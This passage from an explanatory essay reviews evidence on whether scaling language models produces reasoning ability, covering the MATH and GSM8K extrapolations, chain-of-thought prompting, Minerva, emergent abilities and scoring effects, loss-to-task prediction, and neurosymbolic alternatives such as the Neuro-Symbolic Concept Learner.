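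Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) found a subtler sign of dependence on the training data in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*. They used three models from EleutherAI, a research group that had published its training data, so they could count how often each number appeared in it. For the largest model, with two worked examples in the prompt, accuracy on the most common tenth of numbers exceeded accuracy on the rarest tenth by 17 percentage points in addition and 78 in multiplication. The model did over 20 points better when multiplying 24 by other numbers than when multiplying 23, although a general method of multiplication should not depend on how often a number appears in the training data.

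Common numbers also tend to be small or round, and people find 20 × 18 easier than 23 × 18, so part of the gap may reflect difficulty rather than familiarity. The largest model in the study had 6 billion parameters, about a thirtieth as many as GPT-3. The result was good evidence that such models relied on familiar numbers, but it could not show whether larger or better-trained models would too.

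Language models no longer have this weakness with simple sums. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 100% on simple addition and subtraction, although it has about a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters and had no special training in arithmetic. The paper also found that the network processes different digit positions along separate internal pathways, which looks more like calculating answers than recalling memorised ones.

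### Two extrapolations from 2021

The most discouraging extrapolation concerned MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 high-school competition problems. One asks how many different groups of two marbles Tom can choose from a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow ones. The answer is seven, for six pairs of different colours and one pair of yellows. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) gave 20 problems to six people. A student who disliked mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. The models they tested scored between 3.0% and 6.9%.

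Size hardly seemed to matter. A version of GPT-2 with 0.1 billion parameters scored 5.4% and one with 1.5 billion scored 6.9%. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters but no fine-tuning on the problems, scored 5.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues assumed that accuracy rises by a fixed amount each time the number of parameters is multiplied by ten. The two GPT-2 scores put that amount at about 1.3 percentage points, so getting from 6.9% to 40% would take about 26 tenfold increases:

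1.5 × 10⁹ × 10²⁶ ≈ 10³⁵ parameters

That is more than 10²³ times the size of GPT-3. Hendrycks and colleagues called a model that large impractical and said the field would need "new algorithmic advancements". Yet their results showed that the right training text could matter far more than size. They had first trained the GPT-2 models on a large collection of exercises and worked solutions, and the smallest matched a version of GPT-3 130 times larger without this training.

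That October Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, made a similar calculation for GSM8K, a set of 8,500 easier word problems that take two to eight steps of ordinary arithmetic. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on the training problems and estimated, by what they called a naive extrapolation, that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of the test problems. This is about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3 has. (The benchmark had flaws of its own. One of the three sample problems in the paper asks how many of 36 sodas are left after three people have three each, two have four each and one has five. The printed answer is 11, but the right answer is 14.)

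Cobbe and colleagues cited the estimate as a reason to try methods other than making models larger. They trained a second network, called a verifier, to judge solutions. The first model wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and they kept the one the verifier rated most likely to be right. This raised scores about as much as making the model 30 times larger. They also found that a 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of the problems when it wrote out its steps and 5.2% when it gave only the answer.

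### Pronouns and common sense

On the best-known test of common sense, models reached high scores early, and the dispute was about whether those scores showed common sense. In 2011 the AI researcher Hector Levesque proposed a test made of Winograd schemas, pairs of sentences in which changing a word or two changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" is the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small", "it" is the suitcase. Levesque ruled out sentences that a program could solve by noticing which words often occur together, so a right answer here seemed to require knowing how objects fit into containers.

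In a 2016 contest based on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether machines can work out what a pronoun refers to, no system did much better than chance. By late 2019 a fine-tuned model had reached 90%, and GPT-3 then scored 88% without any worked examples. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) accepted that machines had beaten the test but saw little evidence that they could reason with common sense consistently. The group, which included Marcus and two of the test's creators, said it had been wrong to assume that a machine needs common sense to interpret the pronouns. It credited Hofstadter with warning Davis in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks instead.

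This was candid, and their view had independent support in 2022 from the blunders that Marcus and Davis had collected. But it meant that the test could only count against language models, because their failures were taken as evidence that they lacked common sense, and the test was judged not to measure common sense once they passed it.

In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) had tried to rescue the idea with a larger and cleaner test. They paid online workers to write tens of thousands of similar problems, then removed those with hidden clues. To find these problems, they used a language model to turn each one into a list of numbers, trained 64 simple classifiers on random samples of the lists, and discarded problems that at least three-quarters of the classifiers got right. They repeated this until few such problems remained. People scored 94% on the final set, and the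 best model scored 79%.

A later system reached 91%. Kocijan and colleagues again blamed the test, and some of its questions were poor. One asks whether a waiter cannot cover round tables with square tablecloths because the tables or the tablecloths "were square". General-purpose models improved with size. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists scores of 69% for Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, 80% for Llama 2 with 70 billion, and 87.5% for GPT-4. It also found that models did worse on reworded questions, though not because they had memorised the originals. High scores on WinoGrande therefore overstate how reliably these models resolve pronouns, but even the results on reworded questions do not suggest a ceiling on performance.

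### Stacking blocks

The planning results were much worse. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo et al., 2022) tested models on Blocksworld, an old symbolic AI exercise in which a planner rearranges stacks of blocks, holding one at a time and moving a block only if nothing is on top of it. It gave models the rules in English, a solved example and a new problem. In one problem, a red block sits on a blue one, a yellow block sits on an orange one, and the goal is to have the orange block on the red one. The shortest plan has four moves: lift the yellow block off the orange one, put it on the table, pick up the orange block and stack it on the red one. A program checks whether every move is legal and whether the plan reaches the goal.

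A follow-up, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), tested two versions of GPT-3 and an open model of about the same size, BLOOM. On average, only about 3% of the models' plans were valid. Fine-tuning made little difference, and people did far better.

This was stronger evidence than the trick questions, since Valmeekam and colleagues generated the problems at random and the answers could not be marked too strictly. But the models were all of a similar size, so the study could not show how performance changed with scale. The basic prompt also asked for only a list of moves, so a model could not write down where the blocks were after each move.

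### Writing out the steps

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the first method to break the trend in word problems. It changed only the worked examples in the prompt and needed no further training. The paper's main example is a question about how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more.

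An ordinary prompt contains a problem about Roger's tennis balls with only its answer, 11, and then asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it started with 23, used 20 and bought 6 more. The model answers 27, which is wrong. The chain-of-thought prompt adds the working to the tennis-ball answer: Roger started with 5 balls, 2 cans of 3 balls make 6 more, and 5 + 6 = 11. The model then writes out the working for the cafeteria problem too, subtracting 20 from 23 to get 3 and adding 6 to get 9, which is correct.

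Prompting with eight examples that had written-out reasoning steps raised the GSM8K score of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, from 18% to 57%. The largest GPT-3 model had scored slightly lower with fine-tuning and a verifier.

Writing out reasoning steps might have helped only because a model does more computation when it writes more. Wei and colleagues tested this by having the model write a row of dots, as long as the equation needed to solve the problem, before its answer. The model did about as well as with an ordinary prompt. Putting the reasoning steps after the answer did not help either, so the model was evidently using the content of the steps.

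Chain-of-thought prompting did not help models below roughly 100 billion parameters, which wrote fluent but illogical steps and often scored lower than without it. Hendrycks and colleagues had similarly found that GPT-2's score on MATH fell from 6.9% to 5.3% when it wrote out full solutions. They suspected that early mistakes threw off the rest of the solution, and that the technique might work once models made fewer of them. Researchers still dispute whether such abilities appear suddenly, but extending a line through small models' scores would not have predicted the gain.

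### Mathematical text and majority votes

In June 2022, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues introduced Minerva in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. They trained PaLM further on scientific papers and on web pages chosen for their mathematics, keeping the formulas intact, and combined this training with chain of thought.

The other improvement was to sample many answers, a method introduced that March in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). The model solves the same problem repeatedly, with some randomness, and the most common final answer is chosen. This works because wrong solutions tend to reach different answers. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and its mistakes are spread evenly over six wrong answers. A single attempt will usually be wrong, but in 64 attempts the right answer should appear about 26 times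 and each wrong one only about 6 times. Voting does not help when the model keeps making the same mistake on a problem.

| Parameters | PaLM on MATH | After training on mathematical text (Minerva) | Minerva with a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

With majority voting, the smallest Minerva model scored almost three times as high as a PaLM model more than 60 times its size. Size still made a difference, and a larger one with the better method. Going from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters added 7 percentage points to PaLM's score and 25 to Minerva's score with voting.

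The table also shows what was wrong with the extrapolation to 10³⁵ parameters. The same line gives a score of about 10% at 540 billion parameters, and PaLM, which is that size, scored 8.8%. (The comparison is rough, because Hendrycks and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-2 on MATH problems, whereas PaLM was not fine-tuned on them.) The line was therefore a reasonable forecast for one way of training and using a model, but not for large models in general, because better training text and voting raised scores at every size and made the line steeper. The GSM8K estimate failed in the same way. Minerva with voting solved 78.5% of those problems, close to the 80% that was estimated to need a model some 18,500 times larger.

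Hendrycks and colleagues had made their estimate conditional on the trend continuing and had called for new algorithms. A supporter of scaling could reply that Minerva was still an ordinary transformer trained to predict text. Both points are fair. Minerva is evidence against both the view that a larger GPT-3 would be enough and the view that mathematics required a different kind of network.

### The forecast for MATH

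Professional forecasters made much the same mistake. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of the MATH paper, commissioned forecasts from the platform Hypermind of the best score on MATH in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The forecasters expected 12.7% in 2022 and just over 50% in 2025, and Steinhardt found the second figure surprisingly high. On 30 June 2022, the day the first forecast came due, Google announced that Minerva had scored 50.3%, as Steinhardt recounts in *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022).

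If the forecast had come due a day earlier, the official record would still have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked too optimistic. One score on one date is therefore a poor test of forecasting skill. But the result was still surprising, because a second group that Steinhardt had paid, Samotsvety, had put the chance of a score above 50% at only about one in four, even by 2026. He had chosen Samotsvety for its good track record and interest in AI.

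For the following year, Steinhardt estimated each possible source of improvement separately, including larger models, more mathematical training text and better use of chains of thought. The score in June 2023 was 69.6%, close to the middle of his range, though he admits in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) that he forgot larger models would also train on more general data. Forecasters later did well on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems with answers that a program can check. Epoch AI's *How Well Did Forecasters Predict 2025 AI Progress* reports that the best score was 2.0% when the forecasts were made, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%.

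### Apple's two papers

*GSM-Symbolic*, by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, raised the objection again in October 2024, when the leading models were scoring above 90% on GSM8K. It turned 100 of the benchmark's problems into templates and varied the names and numbers. Most models scored somewhat lower than on the originals, and their scores differed from one version to the next.

Adding an irrelevant remark lowered scores much more, by as much as 65%, and by 17.5% for OpenAI's o1-preview. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

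Chance could account for many of the smaller drops. A model that is right 90% of the time will often score anywhere from 84% to 96% on a set of 100 problems. The kiwi result is harder to dismiss. The models may have assumed that the five small kiwis mattered because school problems rarely mention a number without a reason, and a pupil might assume the same. That would still mean the models were relying on how such problems are usually written, which was Apple's point. The much smaller drop for o1-preview suggested that the weakness was not a fixed property of language models.

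In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Mirzadeh and other Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made harder one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs, one disc at a time, from one peg to another, using a third, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five discs, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen. Beyond a certain puzzle size, every model's accuracy fell to zero. The models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached that size, and putting the algorithm in the prompt did not help.

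In a short reply written with the AI model Claude Opus, Alex Lawsen pointed out that the full list of moves for the largest towers would exceed the models' output limits. Some of the river-crossing puzzles in the study also had no solution, so no model could have passed them. When Lawsen asked for a program to print the moves for fifteen discs, the models did well, though he ran only a few trials.

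This reply explains only some of the failures. A list of 1,023 moves would have fit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed a solvable river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves, though it almost always solved the five-disc tower. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that river crossings of this size are rare on the web. If so, familiarity was still helping the models, as it had helped them multiply 24.

The larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles mostly test whether a model can follow a procedure without error. To get all 1,023 moves of the ten-disk puzzle right nine times out of ten, it must make fewer than about one error in 10,000 moves. Few people could do that by hand either, and anyone who needed the list of moves would write a program. The collapse in accuracy is useful evidence about reliability over long outputs, but it does little to show that the models could not work out a solution.

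### Where the scores stand in 2026

AI no longer has a visible ceiling in mathematics with checkable answers. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the benchmark's hardest set of problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores for their systems at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling Through 2026* (2026) mentions news that AI had proved dozens of obscure theorems. The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis that prompted Aaronson's joke about stochastic parrots followed in November. Developers trained these systems with extensive reinforcement learning,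 so the scores do not show what size alone would have achieved.

Ordinary language models improved slowly at planning, while reasoning models improved quickly. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), from Valmeekam's group, reports that the best ordinary model had scored 62.6% on Blocksworld by September 2024, compared with 97.8% for OpenAI's o1-preview. The study also used Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the logic of the puzzle but replaces phrases such as "pick up" with unrelated words. Ordinary models still did very badly on this version, and o1-preview scored 52.8%. A conventional planning program solves both versions perfectly because the names don't affect it. o1-preview solved only about a quarter of the problems that had more blocks and needed at least 20 moves.

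A year later, Augusto Corrêa and colleagues found in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning problems as LAMA, a strong conventional planner. Some papers still rely on older results, a habit that Bowman criticised in 2021. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), for example, says standard language models fail reliably beyond a few blocks, but the work it cites for this is from 2023 and 2024.

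The longest-lasting weakness is that models do worse when a familiar kind of problem looks unfamiliar. Razeghi and colleagues found this with rare numbers, *WinoWhat* with reworded sentences, and Valmeekam's group with renamed actions. GPT-5.2 also showed it in the CLadder tests of causal reasoning. Corrêa and colleagues found that disguising the words still lowered the scores of every language model they tested, including GPT-5, though by less than earlier studies had reported for older models.

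## Whether falling loss predicts reasoning

The failed extrapolations for MATH and GSM8K were part of a wider problem. Scaling laws predicted a model's loss, but nobody had a reliable formula for turning loss into a score on a particular task. So a sceptic could accept all the published curves and still doubt that lower loss would improve reasoning.

### A disappointed reader of the GPT-3 paper

The blogger nostalgebraist raised an early version of this doubt in a May 2020 review, *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen later treated that title as the consensus of the time. Nostalgebraist thought GPT-2 had already shown what larger transformers could do, and so complained that GPT-3 was just a bigger GPT-2.

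Brown and colleagues presented GPT-3 as a model that picks up tasks from examples in its prompt. But in one of their graphs, most of the improvement came from the first example and little from the rest. In the arithmetic tests they put 50 solved sums in the prompt, and nostalgebraist asked what a model could learn from the fiftieth that it had not learned from the forty-ninth. In a more interesting test, Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 the definition of an invented word, such as "farduddle" (to jump up and down really fast), and asked for a sentence using it. GPT-3 succeeded all six times, but they gave this result little attention in the paper.

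In the discussion under the review, nostalgebraist pointed out that the loss fell smoothly but many task scores did not rise smoothly. Some were too noisy to show a trend. Others had nearly levelled off by 175 billion parameters, well below the scores of fine-tuned models. One of these was Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. A reader replied that the curve might be flat because the network was unsuited to the task or because it was still too small, and that it was impossible to tell which from the curve alone.

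Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3's design limited its performance on Word in Context, and they suggested a network that reads text in both directions. But Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) reported in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that PaLM beat chance on the test without that change, after about eight times as much training compute as GPT-3. This shows that the flat curve was weak evidence of a limit, though not that PaLM matched fine-tuned models, which was nostalgebraist's standard.

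nostalgebraist later stood by most of the review but withdrew some of it. It had been worth finding out what such a large increase in size would do, even if the answer was nothing especially new. nostalgebraist had also not realised that OpenAI seriously expected people to use language models through prompts.

### Gopher's uneven gains

DeepMind published much better data in December 2021, when it introduced Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) compares Gopher with smaller models trained on the same text for the same number of tokens, so differences in their scores came from size and the compute that goes with it. On 79 of 152 tasks, Gopher did more than 25% better than the best model with up to 7.1 billion parameters. On 57 tasks the gain was smaller, and on 16 there was none.

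Scale improved performance most in medicine, science and the humanities, and least in mathematics, logic and common sense. DeepMind's Gopher did worse than a smaller model on abstract algebra and high-school mathematics. DeepMind concluded that for some kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning it was "unlikely that scale alone will lead to performance breakthroughs". In a fact-checking test, larger models were better at telling true claims from false ones, but no better at telling false claims from claims the evidence could not settle. DeepMind took this to mean that larger models knew more facts but had not gained a deeper understanding.

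The Gopher results were good evidence about models that answer immediately. Almost all the tasks were multiple-choice, and the model only assigned a probability to each option, without writing out any working. Minerva made a large gain on MATH only six months later. That gain did not depend on scale alone, so it does not contradict DeepMind, but anyone who took the Gopher results as a general forecast for mathematics would have been badly wrong.

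Other results from the same study show why extrapolating from small models is risky. On a multiple-choice high-school reading exam, the three smaller models scored 27%, 26% and 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while Gopher scored 72%. On MMLU, a set of exams in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60%. Forecasters on Hypermind, which also produced the MATH forecasts, had expected the best score by June 2022 to be 57%.

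### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic described the combination of predictable loss and unpredictable performance on specific tasks as a general property of large models. They pointed to GPT-3, whose accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8% to 80% between the two largest models, although the loss had fallen smoothly throughout. They compared this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a single day than for a season.

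Such a change can have little effect on the loss, which is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose the digits in answers to sums make up one token in a million. A model that guesses these digits at random has a loss of about 2.3 on them, so learning to add perfectly would lower its average loss by only 0.0000023. Branwen relied on the same point to argue for scaling, but it also means the total loss gives almost no information about which abilities have improved.

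Ganguli and colleagues thought large models were both attractive and risky to build. Investors can use a scaling law to predict that a bigger model will be better overall, but the developer cannot say in advance what it will be able to do, including what harm it could cause. Some abilities may go unnoticed even after release, because nobody has yet typed the prompt that would reveal them.

BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks from 450 contributors, let researchers look for sudden improvements more widely. According to *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), whose author was one of the contributors, tasks that relied on knowledge or memory improved gradually. Those that needed several steps, or had unforgiving scoring, tended to improve suddenly at a certain size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) gives the formula that the BIG-bench team used to measure this "breakthroughness".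 For scores that rise with size, it is

B = (highest score − lowest score) / √(median of the squared changes between successive models)

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The scores rise by 5, 10 and 70 points, so B, the total rise divided by the median rise, is 85/10 = 8.5. If the scores had risen from 5% to 90% in three equal steps, B would be 3.

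Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a graph, scores stay near chance up to some model size and then rise well above chance. That size varied between families of models. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models began to succeed at 13 billion parameters, but Google's LaMDA models only at 68 billion. They also listed dozens of BIG-bench tasks on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance, and suggested that future models might learn them, though they could not say which ones.

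### How scoring can turn a slope into a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has L steps, each step is right with probability p, and the answer gets credit only if every step is right. If errors are independent, the chance of credit is p^L, as in LeCun's compounding-error argument. For a ten-step answer, raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the chance of credit from about 35% to about 90%.

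| Chance that each step is right | Average number of steps right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

The number of correct steps rises steadily, while the number of correct answers stays near zero and then rises rapidly. A short test exaggerates the effect, because a model that is right 0.1% of the time will probably score zero on 100 questions and look completely incapable.

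Multiple-choice marking can also create a jump in scores, even when a question takes only one step. A model that gives the right option a probability of 24% and a wrong one 26% gets no credit, but it would get full marks if the probabilities shifted slightly towards the right option.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the sudden improvement became gradual. With more test questions, they found that even the small models got some whole answers right. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported in BIG-bench appeared under two scoring rules, multiple choice and exact match. They also produced a similar jump in the scores of a network that compresses and reconstructs images, by counting only the images whose error fell below a chosen cutoff.

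This explains why scores can rise sharply when the underlying improvement is gradual, but the sharp rise still matters to anyone who needs the whole answer to be correct. Berti and colleagues point out that a model that gives 4237 + 5487 as 2724 instead of 9724 has only one token wrong, yet it is out by 7,000. The scoring explanation also does not explain why a model gets better at each step, or how large it must be before p reaches 0.9. Wei and colleagues made a similar objection in 2022, calling scoring "at best an incomplete explanation". They added that jumps also appear on classification tasks, but this objection was weaker because multiple-choice marking can produce those jumps too.

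Schaeffer and colleagues wrote in their paper that some claimed emergent abilities appeared to be mirages and that large models might still have real ones. Schaeffer went further in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

Later experiments do not support that stronger version. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, as summarised by Berti and colleagues, still found jumps when they used scores that give credit for the probability a model assigns to the right option. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* suggests another cause for the jumps. For that paper, researchers trained at least 200 small networks of each size on counting and addition, varying only the random starting values. Near the size where the jump occurred, the networks fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one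 that mostly failed. Larger networks were steadily more likely to succeed, but a researcher who trained only one network of each size could see a sudden jump.

The evidence is still mixed. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang compared thousands of public models on 12 benchmarks and found no sharp jumps. But if different kinds of model improve suddenly at different sizes, pooling them would smooth out the jumps. A book on deep-learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), recommends checking whether a jump remains under other metrics and prompts, and when easy and hard questions are scored separately. It also recommends checking whether anything inside the network changes along with the jump.

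### Predicting task scores

Forecasting abilities from loss also requires knowing how low the loss has to be. Branwen had used human performance as a reference point, estimating that people predict text better than the models of 2020. *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, a forum post, points out that GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 were already better than people at guessing the next word, yet could not answer questions as well as people. Human-level prediction is therefore not enough for human-level ability. A supporter can reply that the abilities will come as the loss approaches its minimum. The post answers that a giant table of memorised text would also approach the minimum given enough data, so the argument is useful only if a language model can get there with a practical amount of data and compute.

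In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) made the most direct test of whether loss predicts task scores. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had fitted a simple curve relating models' scores to their loss. Only 18 of the tasks, or 39%, followed the curve closely. On the others, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or were too noisy to show a clear trend.

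Small choices in experimental setup also changed the results. For one question-answering test, which of two training datasets looked better depended on whether the researchers measured loss on ordinary web text or on computer code. Scores on a commonsense test followed a clean trend in one group's models but rose and fell in another's.

The 39% describes one collection of models and tasks, and larger models might do better or worse. Lourie and colleagues used data from two existing projects, in one of which the largest model had only 1 billion parameters. They found that one apparent lack of trend arose because the models' losses were too similar. They also expected that better methods might overcome some of the difficulties.

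Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them on 12 tasks at many points during training. Models with the same loss got similar scores, whatever their size. On MMLU and GSM8K, scores stayed near chance until the loss fell below a threshold and then rose quickly. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) had found a similar pattern in BIG-bench, where the tasks that improved suddenly did so once the loss fell below about 2.1.

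These results support the view that loss and ability are closely connected. But someone whose models all had losses above the threshold would have seen a flat line and could not have told where it would end. Some newer methods try to avoid this problem by replacing the overall loss with a more informative measure. Meta, for example, first predicted Llama 3's loss on the answers to a particular benchmark, then used that loss to predict its score. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues instead inferred a few underlying abilities from the benchmark scores of many public models and related those abilities to compute.

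Even a good formula of this kind applies only to models trained in similar ways. Berti and colleagues cite a case in which two models had the same loss on text but very different abilities. The connection between loss and ability is weaker still for reasoning models, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at mathematics without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

### Could anything refute the strong hypothesis?

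Rushing and Gomez-Lavin object that nobody can refute the strong scaling hypothesis, because new abilities are unpredictable and any missing ability may still appear in the next model. They also question the tests. People who do well on one reasoning test tend to do well on others, which is why psychologists think the tests measure a common ability. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that nobody has shown this for language models, so a model's score on a human IQ test means very little. They recommend that researchers publish their predictions and scoring methods before running the tests.

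Their objection is fair when supporters promise only that something new will appear. But evidence can count against a vague hypothesis without refuting it. If several much larger models had gained no new abilities, most people would have lost confidence in scaling, whatever its supporters said. A forecaster can also make the hypothesis testable by naming a benchmark, a score and a date, as the Hypermind forecasters did.

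Sceptics were often just as vague, predicting that scale would fail at "real" reasoning without naming a task or model size. In November 2021 nostalgebraist complained, in *larger language models may disappoint you*, that everyone else seemed either too impressed by scaling or not impressed enough. Supporters pointed to the smooth loss curve and critics to flat scores on tests like Word in Context, but neither justified a confident prediction about whether the next model would reason well.

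## Rival systems: what neurosymbolic AI proposed and produced

Some sceptics based their case on working systems they could compare with large language models, as well as on predictions. Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with symbolic components, such as a program interpreter, a search procedure or a proof checker. Its supporters wanted the networks to handle perception and learning, and the symbolic components to handle exact reasoning.

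### Marcus's proposal and the debate with Bengio

In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) set out the case three months before GPT-3 appeared. His simplest example is a network that learns to copy binary numbers but is trained only on even ones. A person who sees that 0010 gives 0010 and 1000 gives 1000 will copy 1111 as 1111. A multilayer perceptron, a basic kind of neural network, typically outputs 1110, because the last digit was always 0 in training. Marcus reports that extra layers do not help. The networks in the SCAN tests failed on "jump" for much the same reason.

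An ordinary computer program avoids this mistake because its programmer writes the rule for a variable, x, so it works for any value of x, including values nobody has tried. Marcus calls this symbol manipulation. He thinks people do it too, and cites his 1999 experiment in which seven-month-old infants picked up the pattern in "la ta ta" and recognised it in syllables they had not heard before.

Symbol manipulation does not explain how a system learns its rules, so Marcus proposed combining it with deep learning. He also wanted a large store of abstract and causal knowledge, methods of reasoning, and "cognitive models", internal records of the people and things in a situation that the system updates as events happen. He admitted that writing such knowledge by hand had gone badly. CYC, a database of common sense that Doug Lenat began in 1984, had taken thousands of person-years of work and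 produced little.

Marcus answered Sutton's bitter lesson by pointing out that its examples, such as Go and speech recognition, are closed-ended, while common sense is not. He also noted that some famous successes were already hybrids, such as DeepMind's AlphaGo, which combined neural networks with a symbolic search through possible moves. But Sutton could also cite AlphaGo in his favor, since search is one of the two general methods he recommended.

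Marcus and Bengio had debated these questions in Montreal in December 2019. Both thought that existing networks generalised poorly beyond their training data, but they disagreed about the remedy. Bengio later bet that variants of deep learning could achieve "symbolic-like computation" by means very different from those of classical AI. Marcus bet that any robust system would contain some mechanism for attaching values to variables. He conceded that engineers might build such a mechanism into a network without realising it, and said he would count that as a victory for both sides.

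### Six kinds of hybrid

d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, reviewed two decades of research and predicted that neurosymbolic systems would be the "third wave" of AI. They discuss a classification that the computer scientist Henry Kautz had presented that year.

| Type | How it combines networks and symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An ordinary network takes in and produces symbols, such as words | Machine translation |
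| 2 | A network works with a symbolic problem solver | AlphaGo |
| 3 | A network and a symbolic system do different tasks and exchange results | The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner |
| 4 | Engineers put symbolic knowledge into a network's training data | A network trained on solved calculus problems |
| 5 | Engineers turn logical rules into part of a network's loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
| 6 | A network does true symbolic reasoning internally | No complete example in 2020 |

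GPT-3 belongs to Type 1, although d'Avila Garcez and Lamb note that some would call it a stretch to count ordinary deep learning as neurosymbolic. The categories are so broad that a forecast that successful AI will be neurosymbolic conveys very little unless the type is specified.

In Type 5, a rule can affect learning without a separate reasoning program. Suppose the rule is that every cat is an animal, and a network rates a picture 0.9 for "cat" but only 0.3 for "animal". A common way to score "if A then B" when truth values range from 0 to 1 is min(1, 1 − A + B), which here gives 0.4. Training then adjusts the network to raise that score while fitting the data. The rule can help even with unlabelled pictures, but the network may still break it.

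d'Avila Garcez and Lamb thought the central choice for the next decade was whether to reason inside the network or to connect it to a separate symbolic system. They had spent most of their careers on the first approach and found it more interesting scientifically, but they suggested that the second might work best in practice.

### The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner

Mao, Gan and colleagues took the second approach in *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (2019). Their system answers questions about CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated pictures of coloured blocks, balls and cylinders. One question is whether the red object left of the green cube has the same shape as the purple matte thing.

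A vision network first finds the objects and turns each into a list of numbers. A language network then translates the question into a short program:

1. Find the green cube.
2. Find the objects to its left, and keep the red one.
3. Find the purple matte object.
4. Compare the two shapes.

Ordinary code runs the program. At each step it keeps a probability for every object. In a picture of four objects, the search for the green cube might return 0.01, 0.02, 0.98 and 0.01. Because these probabilities vary smoothly, the system can use a wrong answer to work out how to adjust the vision network. The language network learns by reinforcement, with a reward when its program produces the right answer. Mao and colleagues began training with short questions about simple scenes and gradually increased the difficulty.

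The system's main advantage was that it needed much less data. TbD and MAC were two of the best rival systems.

| System | Trained on all the images | Trained on 10% of the images |
|---|---|---|
| Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| MAC | 98.9% | 67.3% |
| TbD | 99.1% | 54.2% |

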